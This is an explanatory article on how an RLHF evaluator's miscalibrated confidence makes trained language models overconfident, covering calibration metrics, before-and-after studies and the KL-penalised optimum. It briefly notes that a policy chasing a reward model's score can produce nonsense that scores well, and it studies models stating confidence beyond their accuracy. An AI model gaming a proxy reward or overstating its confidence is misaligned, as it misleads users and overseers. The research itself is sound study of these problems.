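# How an Evaluator's Miscalibrated Confidence Makes Trained Language Models Overconfident

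## What calibration means for a model and for the evaluator that trains it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It learns most of what it knows from a very large body of existing text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of this later training, an evaluator scores what the model writes. The evaluator can be a person, a second model fitted to people's preferences, another language model acting as judge, or a program that checks answers against an answer key.

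A model is overconfident when its confidence in its answers exceeds the share it gets right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its errors. They also repeat a finding, dating back to GPT-4, that training on human preferences tends to damage calibration, the match between confidence and success, even as accuracy rises. An overconfident evaluator, or one that gives higher scores to confident-sounding text, might well produce an overconfident model. But the evaluator's confidence and the model's are about different things, so we need to look at the training procedure to see how one could lead to the other.

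### How an evaluator trains a policy

The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

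The evaluator is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. At OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between six pairs (from four responses) and 36 (from nine).

Developers use the pairs to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r of a response. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores with preferences:

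P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference between two responses' scores, it gives the probability that people will choose the higher-scoring one. This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a lead of one point, 88% for two points and 98% for four. The difference is therefore a degree of confidence about which response people will choose, expressed as log odds. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score changes no probability, and a single score of 3.2 is not a probability. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for an extra calibration step before anyone uses a single score as confidence.

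To fit the reward model, developers lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, 0.13 at two points and 0.02 at four. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so training on a pair that the reward model already orders correctly still widens the gap between the two scores. Similar pairs in which the labellers made the opposite choice narrow the gap. With unlimited data, these effects balance when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. With limited data, a flexible enough model can order nearly all its training pairs correctly and then keep lowering the loss just by widening its leads. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) described this process in ordinary classifiers. Nothing in the reward model's loss rules it out, since fitting a reward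 model is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

Then comes the policy's turn. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with above-average scores become more probable and those with below-average scores less so. This repeats over many batches. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, a policy that chases its score without limit can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

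reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The penalty is 2.3β for a response that training has made ten times as probable. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. The smaller β is, the further a given difference in score can move the policy's probabilities from their starting point.

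Training pipelines have grown more complex since 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ones with many rounds of training. Two changes affect the evaluator. First, an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare two responses, can supply the preference labels instead of people. Second, for mathematics or code, an automatic checker can replace the reward model, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

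### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Guo and colleagues give the standard definition of calibration, in which confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Suppose a policy has answered ten questions as follows.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right |
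| 4 | 90% | right |
| 5 | 90% | wrong |
| 6 | 60% | right |
| 7 | 60% | right |
| 8 | 60% | wrong |
| 9 | 60% | wrong |
| 10 | 60% | wrong |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

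Suppose a model answers five questions at 90% confidence and gets four right, a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. It answers another five at 60% confidence and gets two right, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. In real data, confidences take many values, and researchers have to group them into bins. The ECE depends on how they draw those bins, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

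The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, the four right answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a policy gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is 60%, the expected score is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%.

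AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of bets won, with each tie counting as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information.

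Each measure can mislead on its own. Compare the policy above with some that give the same confidence every time:

| Confidence given | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| Always 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Always 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Always 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

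The policy that always gives 90% goes from the worst ECE in the table to a perfect one just by getting more questions right, with no change in its confidence. Its Brier score also falls. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the score for a constant confidence q and accuracy a as q² + a(1 − 2q), which for q = 0.9 drops by 0.08 with every ten-point gain in accuracy. This makes the effects of training harder to study, because training usually changes accuracy too. A policy's ECE can improve during training even if its confidence doesn't get any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

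A similar pattern appears in *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), which tested Qwen3 30B, an open model, on grade-school arithmetic and trivia. The model got 96% of the arithmetic right, with an ECE of 0.026 and an AUROC of 0.787. It got 73% of the trivia right, with an ECE of 0.181 and an AUROC of 0.859. By ECE, the model looks about seven times better calibrated on arithmetic, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better on trivia. The difference in accuracy probably explains much of the difference in ECE.

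The policy that always gives 60% has an ECE of zero, better than the original policy's, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of this problem in Qwen3 8B, which they trained with a reward that included a Brier penalty on the model's written confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating good answers from bad.

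### The evaluator's own calibration

The same measures apply to a reward model, except that it judges pairs of responses instead of single answers. Among all pairs for which the reward model gives 80% to response A, people should choose A in 80%. Ouyang and colleagues' results show that this confidence should be modest. Their labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72% accuracy when they had trained on those labellers' data, and 70% when they had not. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs should, on average, give about 70% to the response it scores higher.

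Doubling every score an evaluator gives makes it more confident without changing its ranking of responses or its accuracy, so an accuracy test can't detect the change. A one-point lead becomes a two-point lead, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 73% to 88%.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE for reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of four responses. Models with low ECE also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with strict, checkable constraints. Part of the correlation may reflect the problem shown in the table above, because a reward model that is always sure of its choice lowers its ECE by being right more often.

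A reward model estimates the probability that people will choose one response over another, not the probability that the response is true. If 80% of labellers pick the more assertive of two responses, a reward model that gives that response 80% is perfectly calibrated, whether or not that response is correct.

### Where a policy's confidence shows, and what could distort it

The policy's confidence is about whether its answer is right, and researchers read it off in several ways that need not agree.

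Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the policy gives to its possible outputs. For a multiple-choice question, Xie and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all permitted options. For a free-form answer, they have the model write the answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) from the next token. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the confidence is 75%. Across five open models, this confidence had a fairly good average AUROC, between 0.75 and 0.81, but was not well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.11 to 0.26.

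Stated confidence is a number or level that the model writes out, such as "80% sure". Wang and colleagues sampled it from three reasoning models on mathematics problems before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5, and high values were just as common on wrong answers as on correct ones. Hedging is even less precise, and consists of wording such as "I'm not sure, but" or a refusal to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. People in a chat window see only the text, not the token probabilities.

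"Overconfidence" in an evaluator can refer to at least three separate faults. One is that its probabilities are too extreme for its accuracy, as with the doubled scores. This could come from overfitting, or from labels that treat a close call as a certainty.

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still prefer confident wording. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident, relative to being accurate or suitably uncertain. A reward model that correctly learns the labellers' preferences from such data will also favour confident wording.

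The remaining fault is giving no credit for doubt, which an evaluator can do even if its probabilities and preferences are sound. An automatic checker may never make a mistake and still give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which is a correctness-only reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same way as an error. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0.

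These faults should affect the policy differently, if at all. Extreme probabilities enlarge the differences between the evaluator's scores. With β unchanged, larger differences should make the policy concentrate its probability on the responses the evaluator favours, raising its token-probability confidence. This becomes overconfidence only if those responses are wrong more often than the new probabilities imply. However, there is no obvious reason for extreme scores to make the wording more confident, because they amplify whatever preference the evaluator already has. If it scored careful answers higher, exaggerating its scores would lead to more hedging.

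If an evaluator prefers confident wording, the model it trains should hedge less and state higher confidence in its text. The token probabilities of the answer itself might change little, because the model can give the same answer with or without hedging.

The effect of giving no credit for doubt is the hardest to predict. It should train the model to stop refusing. It puts no direct pressure on stated confidence, since "Lyon, 95%" and "Lyon, 55%" earn the same reward, so an overconfident habit from earlier training would go uncorrected. But it does distort token probabilities. If the most likely answer to a question has a 40% chance of being right, the policy earns the most reward by giving that answer every time, so it ends up assigning a probability near 100% to an answer that is right 40% of the time.

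These are all predictions from the structure of the training objective. A fair test would change one property of the evaluator, keep the prompts, starting policy and β fixed, and then measure each form of the policy's confidence separately, using AUROC and accuracy alongside ECE. Measuring the evaluator alone cannot show whether the predictions hold. Thies and colleagues did that for reward models, and they list the effect on fine-tuned language models as a question for future work.

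## Calibration before and after preference training

Most studies of how training changes calibration compare a base model, which has only learned to predict existing text, with a version of it that developers have trained further. Researchers ask both models the same questions and compare how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy, without examining the evaluator.

### Base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tasks, including logic questions that language models often get wrong. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt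 included solved examples.

Calibration depended on the question format, though. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. In another test, they asked the model whether an answer it had written was true. Without solved examples, the probability it gave to "true" was usually close to 50%, and calibration was poor. Since base models are well calibrated when asked in particular ways, a fair comparison has to use the same format for the trained model.

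*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why text prediction should produce calibration. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would lower its prediction loss. If that correction is easy to learn, training should already have made it. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assumed that real training finds all the easy corrections, and tested the consequences of that assumption by experiment. The argument also covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to predict example answers with the same loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, but does not rule it out.

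Researchers asked the model each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This sampled confidence approximates the total probability the model gives to all wordings of that answer. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, were overconfident.

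Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in base models, so poor calibration does not always come from preference training. On grade-school mathematics problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was much lower than its accuracy, which made the models underconfident.

### The first RLHF comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a version of their model that had gone through RLHF. Its token probabilities looked very badly calibrated. They then adjusted its temperature, a number T that flattens the model's probabilities when it is above 1:

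new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model gives its four options probabilities of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%, a temperature of T = 2.5 changes them to 61%, 13%, 13% and 13%. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In the experiment, this same temperature largely fixed calibration on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

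The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes two widely cited plots of GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training, the steps that follow text prediction, to 0.074 afterward. Both figures count the confidence in all four options, so we cannot compare them directly with an ECE that counts only the chosen answer. OpenAI published no results for intermediate stages of post-training.

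### Open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, testing six pairs of downloadable base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. They also separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the model's. With the same plain prompt, average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. Adding the chat template raised the instruction-tuned models' average to 0.22, so training accounted for most of the increase and the template for about a sixth.

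The size of the effect varied widely. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama 3.1 model tested and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma 3 model. Accuracy improved in all six pairs, which would normally lower the ECE of an overconfident model, so these figures probably understate how much confidence rose.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the wrong answers that models gave with near certainty, meaning that the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. On about 22,000 factual questions, five base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers. Their instruction-tuned versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

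That ratio is unreliable. For Qwen3 8B it is 35 in the main comparison but 10 in a second one with the same two models and the same kind of prompts. The confidence measure may also give trained models higher values, because predictable words around an answer raise the average. And accuracy on these questions fell by 8 to 11 points after training, so there were more errors to count. The direction of the difference is more credible, because three of the trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models when the researchers gave them the plain prompts used for base models.

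We cannot tell from these pairs which stage of training made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to identifying the stage by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, since only DPO departs from the prediction loss.

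### What trained models write about their confidence

All these results concern token probabilities or sampled answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the confidence that RLHF models write down is better calibrated. Most of the models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers to each question. They compared these estimates with the probability that the model wrote next to its answer. The questions covered trivia, school science and common misconceptions.

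| Model | Trivia: sampled ECE | Trivia: stated ECE | Science: sampled ECE | Science: stated ECE | Misconceptions: sampled ECE | Misconceptions: stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
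| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The gains were often small outside trivia, but they grew when the prompt asked for several guesses and a probability for each. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE fell to 0.056 on science and 0.198 on misconceptions.

For some models, stated confidence had a better average level than sampled confidence but was worse at picking out the right answers. Tian and colleagues measured a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions on which it is most confident, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On trivia, Claude 1 scored 0.915 with sampled confidence and 0.839 with stated confidence. Llama 2 also did worse with stated confidence, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did slightly better.

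Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was much more poorly calibrated in their six open models. When the models gave a percentage, average ECE was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the instruction-tuned versions in chat format. These numbers do not contradict Tian's, because the tests differ. Tian's models rated answers they had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed each of the four options to the model in turn and asked how confident it was. Three of every four answers were therefore wrong, so a model that gives high confidence to any answer attributed to it will have a very high ECE on this test.

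The researchers showed the trained models identical answers, sometimes in the model's own turn and sometimes in the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced ECE for nearly every model and method, without any retraining. At least part of the overconfidence therefore depends on whose turn the answer appears in, not on the answer itself.

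### One starting model, three kinds of training

Released models differ in many ways, so Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B themselves for 1,600 steps on the same data in three ways, using SFT, DPO, and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. The results below are averages over seven tasks, with confidence taken from label probabilities or, for mathematics and trivia, from the model's yes-or-no judgment of its own answer.

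| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT improved both ECE and AUROC by a wide margin. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, but AUROC stayed level under GRPO and dropped slightly under DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which is roughly consistent with the changes they report. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ECE by 2.8 points, while DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered ECE by 4.6 points. The paper describes both methods as having degraded confidence reliability, but it would be fairer to say that GRPO failed to improve the confidence signal and that DPO weakened it somewhat.

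Qwen3 4B had already gone through GRPO during its original training, so the experiment shows only that more reinforcement learning leaves an overconfident model overconfident, and that SFT afterwards can correct the overconfidence. It does not test what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model.

The repair may not generalize, because the fine-tuning data covered all seven test tasks and included examples of the model judging its own answers, the same task used to measure its confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. In its experiments, GRPO again improved accuracy more than SFT but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on data unlike the training data.

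The two kinds of confidence differ greatly in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a chosen threshold. With the starting model, a threshold of 10% triggered a search on 25% of questions and a threshold of 90% triggered one on 31%, so only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between 10% and 90%. After SFT, the same thresholds triggered searches on 2% and 84% of questions, so about 82% of answers fell in that range. The SFT model could therefore express degrees of doubt, which the starting model rarely did.

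### Is the information lost or only distorted?

A trained model that assigns 99% confidence to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one is badly overconfident, but its confidence still separates the two perfectly. AUROC should fall towards 0.5 if training destroyed a model's information about its own errors. If training only stretched the confidence scale, AUROC should stay about the same and a simple rescaling should reduce ECE.

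Much of the evidence points to distortion. Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.806 after its original reinforcement learning, and another round of GRPO did not lower it. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a single temperature repaired the policy's confidence on three evaluations. The repaired confidence tracked accuracy across a range of levels, which would be impossible if the policy had the same confidence on every question.

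Later attempts at repair corrected less of the miscalibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) chose four models that were notably overconfident after RLHF or DPO, so their results do not describe a typical model. They compared a fitted temperature with further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The familiar test below drew from the same question sets as the fine-tuning, and the new test used a different set of science questions.

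| Model | Familiar test: original ECE | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New test: original ECE | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

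Adjusting the temperature removed 42% to 60% of the expected calibration error (ECE) on the familiar test and 12% to 74% on the new one. Fine-tuning did better in six of the eight comparisons and did not reduce accuracy. But fine-tuning also teaches the model about the questions, so its success is weaker evidence that the original information had survived. A low ECE alone would be weaker evidence still, because when the researchers trained a model only to minimise ECE, it drifted towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

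*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. This method improved calibration on three benchmarks by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods, which suggests that RLHF distorts some predictions more than others.

The way confidence is measured can also limit how much temperature scaling helps. Scaling reduced GPT-3.5's sampled ECE by only about 30% on each of the three question sets that Tian and colleagues used. This may be partly because they drew only ten samples per question. If all ten agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and the formula above keeps it at 100% at any temperature. The model's actual probability might have been 95%, which scaling could have lowered.

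There is some evidence that training makes confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. Xie and colleagues found that DPO lowered AUROC on grade-school mathematics from 0.773 to 0.629, a much bigger drop than the average suggests. Huang and colleagues report a larger gap for semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. In 68% of the trained models' near-certain errors, repeated sampling kept producing the same false answer. However, the repeated sampling they describe covered answers already selected for high confidence. If the AUROC comes from a similar selection, it would be low partly because such answers vary so little.

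Training can reverse a model's confidence signal without removing the information in it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, one of them with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Before the model had written any reasoning, this measure predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.594 in the starting model and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. Because 0.320 is below the chance level of 0.5, the trained model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail, and reversing the signal would give an AUROC of 0.680.

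After the reasoning was complete, the same model's confidence was useful without being reversed. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which was right 57.4% of the time. When they counted only the most confident 10% of solutions, accuracy rose to 62.8%. In a version trained with SFT, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. So, at least for long reasoning, SFT does not always leave the more useful confidence signal.

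A model's wording stays overconfident even after its probabilities are corrected. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that RLHF models still favored phrases that express certainty over phrases that express doubt when researchers raised the temperature to the maximum.

Preference training seems mostly to distort token-probability confidence, and rescaling with a single temperature corrects much of the distortion. This correction is unreliable on new kinds of questions, and DPO in particular may also destroy some information.

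### Newer models

Outside researchers usually cannot compare the leading commercial models before and after preference training, because the companies do not release the base versions. They can still compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, as Lee (2026) did in July 2026 in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* She showed six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, which from a 28-year-old and which from a 45-year-old. Guessing would get a third right.

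| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. The three weakest models were far too confident. Across several versions of the task, five of the six models stated confidence that was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness.

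The study is weak evidence about calibration in general. It uses only three texts, which Lee chose because the youngest writer sounds the oldest. Hundreds of repetitions don't make up for this, because a model that treats formal prose as a sign of age will make the same confident mistake each time. Still, the differences between models are a reason not to assume that every preference-trained model is similarly overconfident, or overconfident at all.

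### Why before-and-after comparisons cannot identify the cause

A base model and its released chat version differ in their SFT data, preference data, any later reinforcement learning and conversation format. Some studies have examined these differences separately. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated the chat template, and Nakkiran and colleagues compared a model before and after DPO, although DPO introduced new data as well as a new loss. SFT may also contribute. Huang and colleagues followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through its training stages and found that SFT had already made its choice of first token less varied before preference training widened the top choice's lead.

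None of these studies measured the evaluator's calibration alongside the policy's. The rise in GPT-4's ECE would look much the same whether the reward model's probabilities were too extreme or part of the training gave no credit for expressing doubt. It could also have happened with a well-calibrated reward model if the KL penalty was too weak to stop the policy from concentrating its probability on the top-scoring answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest more broadly that developers train for what they measure and rarely measure calibration, which could explain why nobody corrected the problem but not what caused it.

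The studies of stated confidence do not isolate the evaluator's preference for confident wording either. Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only in finished RLHF models, and the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had never learned to hold a conversation or rate their own answers in one. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) goes further by changing the evaluator and retraining the policy.

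## How the evaluator's certainty enters the policy's probabilities

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate how an overconfident evaluator would change the policy if training ran to completion. Training usually stops earlier, so the results below show what training pushes the policy toward, though a given policy may not get that far.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

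For a single prompt x, the policy's average reward after the KL penalty is a sum over all possible responses y:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Because r(x, y) equals β · log exp(r(x, y)/β), we can move the score inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets gives each response a positive weight. These weights do not usually add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

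π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) credit this result to earlier work and build the DPO method on it in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

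For two responses A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

Training therefore shifts the log-odds between two responses by the difference in their scores, divided by β.

That difference depends on the labels. Suppose people prefer A in a share p of comparisons, and let d be A's lead in score. The reward model's average loss on this pair is −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d). The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which gives

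d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, in general, a reward model that minimises this loss on the true distribution of comparisons recovers the true reward differences. The lead is 0.41 when p is 60%, 2.20 at 90%, 4.60 at 99% and infinite at 100%.

Combining the two results gives the policy's odds directly:

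π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

### A 60% preference scored as 90%

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 60% of people prefer the first. A calibrated evaluator gives that response a 60% chance of being preferred, while an overconfident one gives it 90%. The table shows how often the optimal policy would choose the first response over the second.

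| β | Evaluator gives 60% | Evaluator gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the evaluator's probability, whether or not that probability is right. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the evaluator's odds, so the calibrated evaluator's 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1, and the overconfident evaluator's 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1.

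The policy's probabilities depend on the evaluator's scores only through the ratio of score to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If an evaluator's log-odds are all too large by the same factor, developers can undo the error by multiplying β by that factor. In the example the factor is 2.20 / 0.41, or about 5.4, and with β = 5.4 the overconfident evaluator produces a policy that chooses the first response 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues note that β can work as a calibration parameter, since reward models tend to overfit their training comparisons. Developers who choose β by checking how the trained policy behaves may therefore correct for an overconfident evaluator without measuring its calibration.

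The correction works only if the exaggeration is uniform. Suppose the evaluator gives 90% on one prompt and 60% on another, when the true preference is 60% on both. Raising β to 5.4 fixes the first prompt but makes the policy choose the preferred response only 52% of the time on the second, so no single value of β is right for both.

The table also shows that training sharpens the policy even when the evaluator is calibrated. At β = 0.1, a calibrated evaluator takes the policy to 98%, so overconfidence can add less than two points. Overconfidence can add more when the true preference is close to 50%. If the true preference is 51%, a calibrated evaluator takes the policy to 60% at β = 0.1, while an evaluator that gives 60% takes it to 98%.

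### When a uniform exaggeration cancels

Some ways of using an evaluator depend only on the order of its scores, not their size. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to train on. Doubling all the scores does not change which response they keep.

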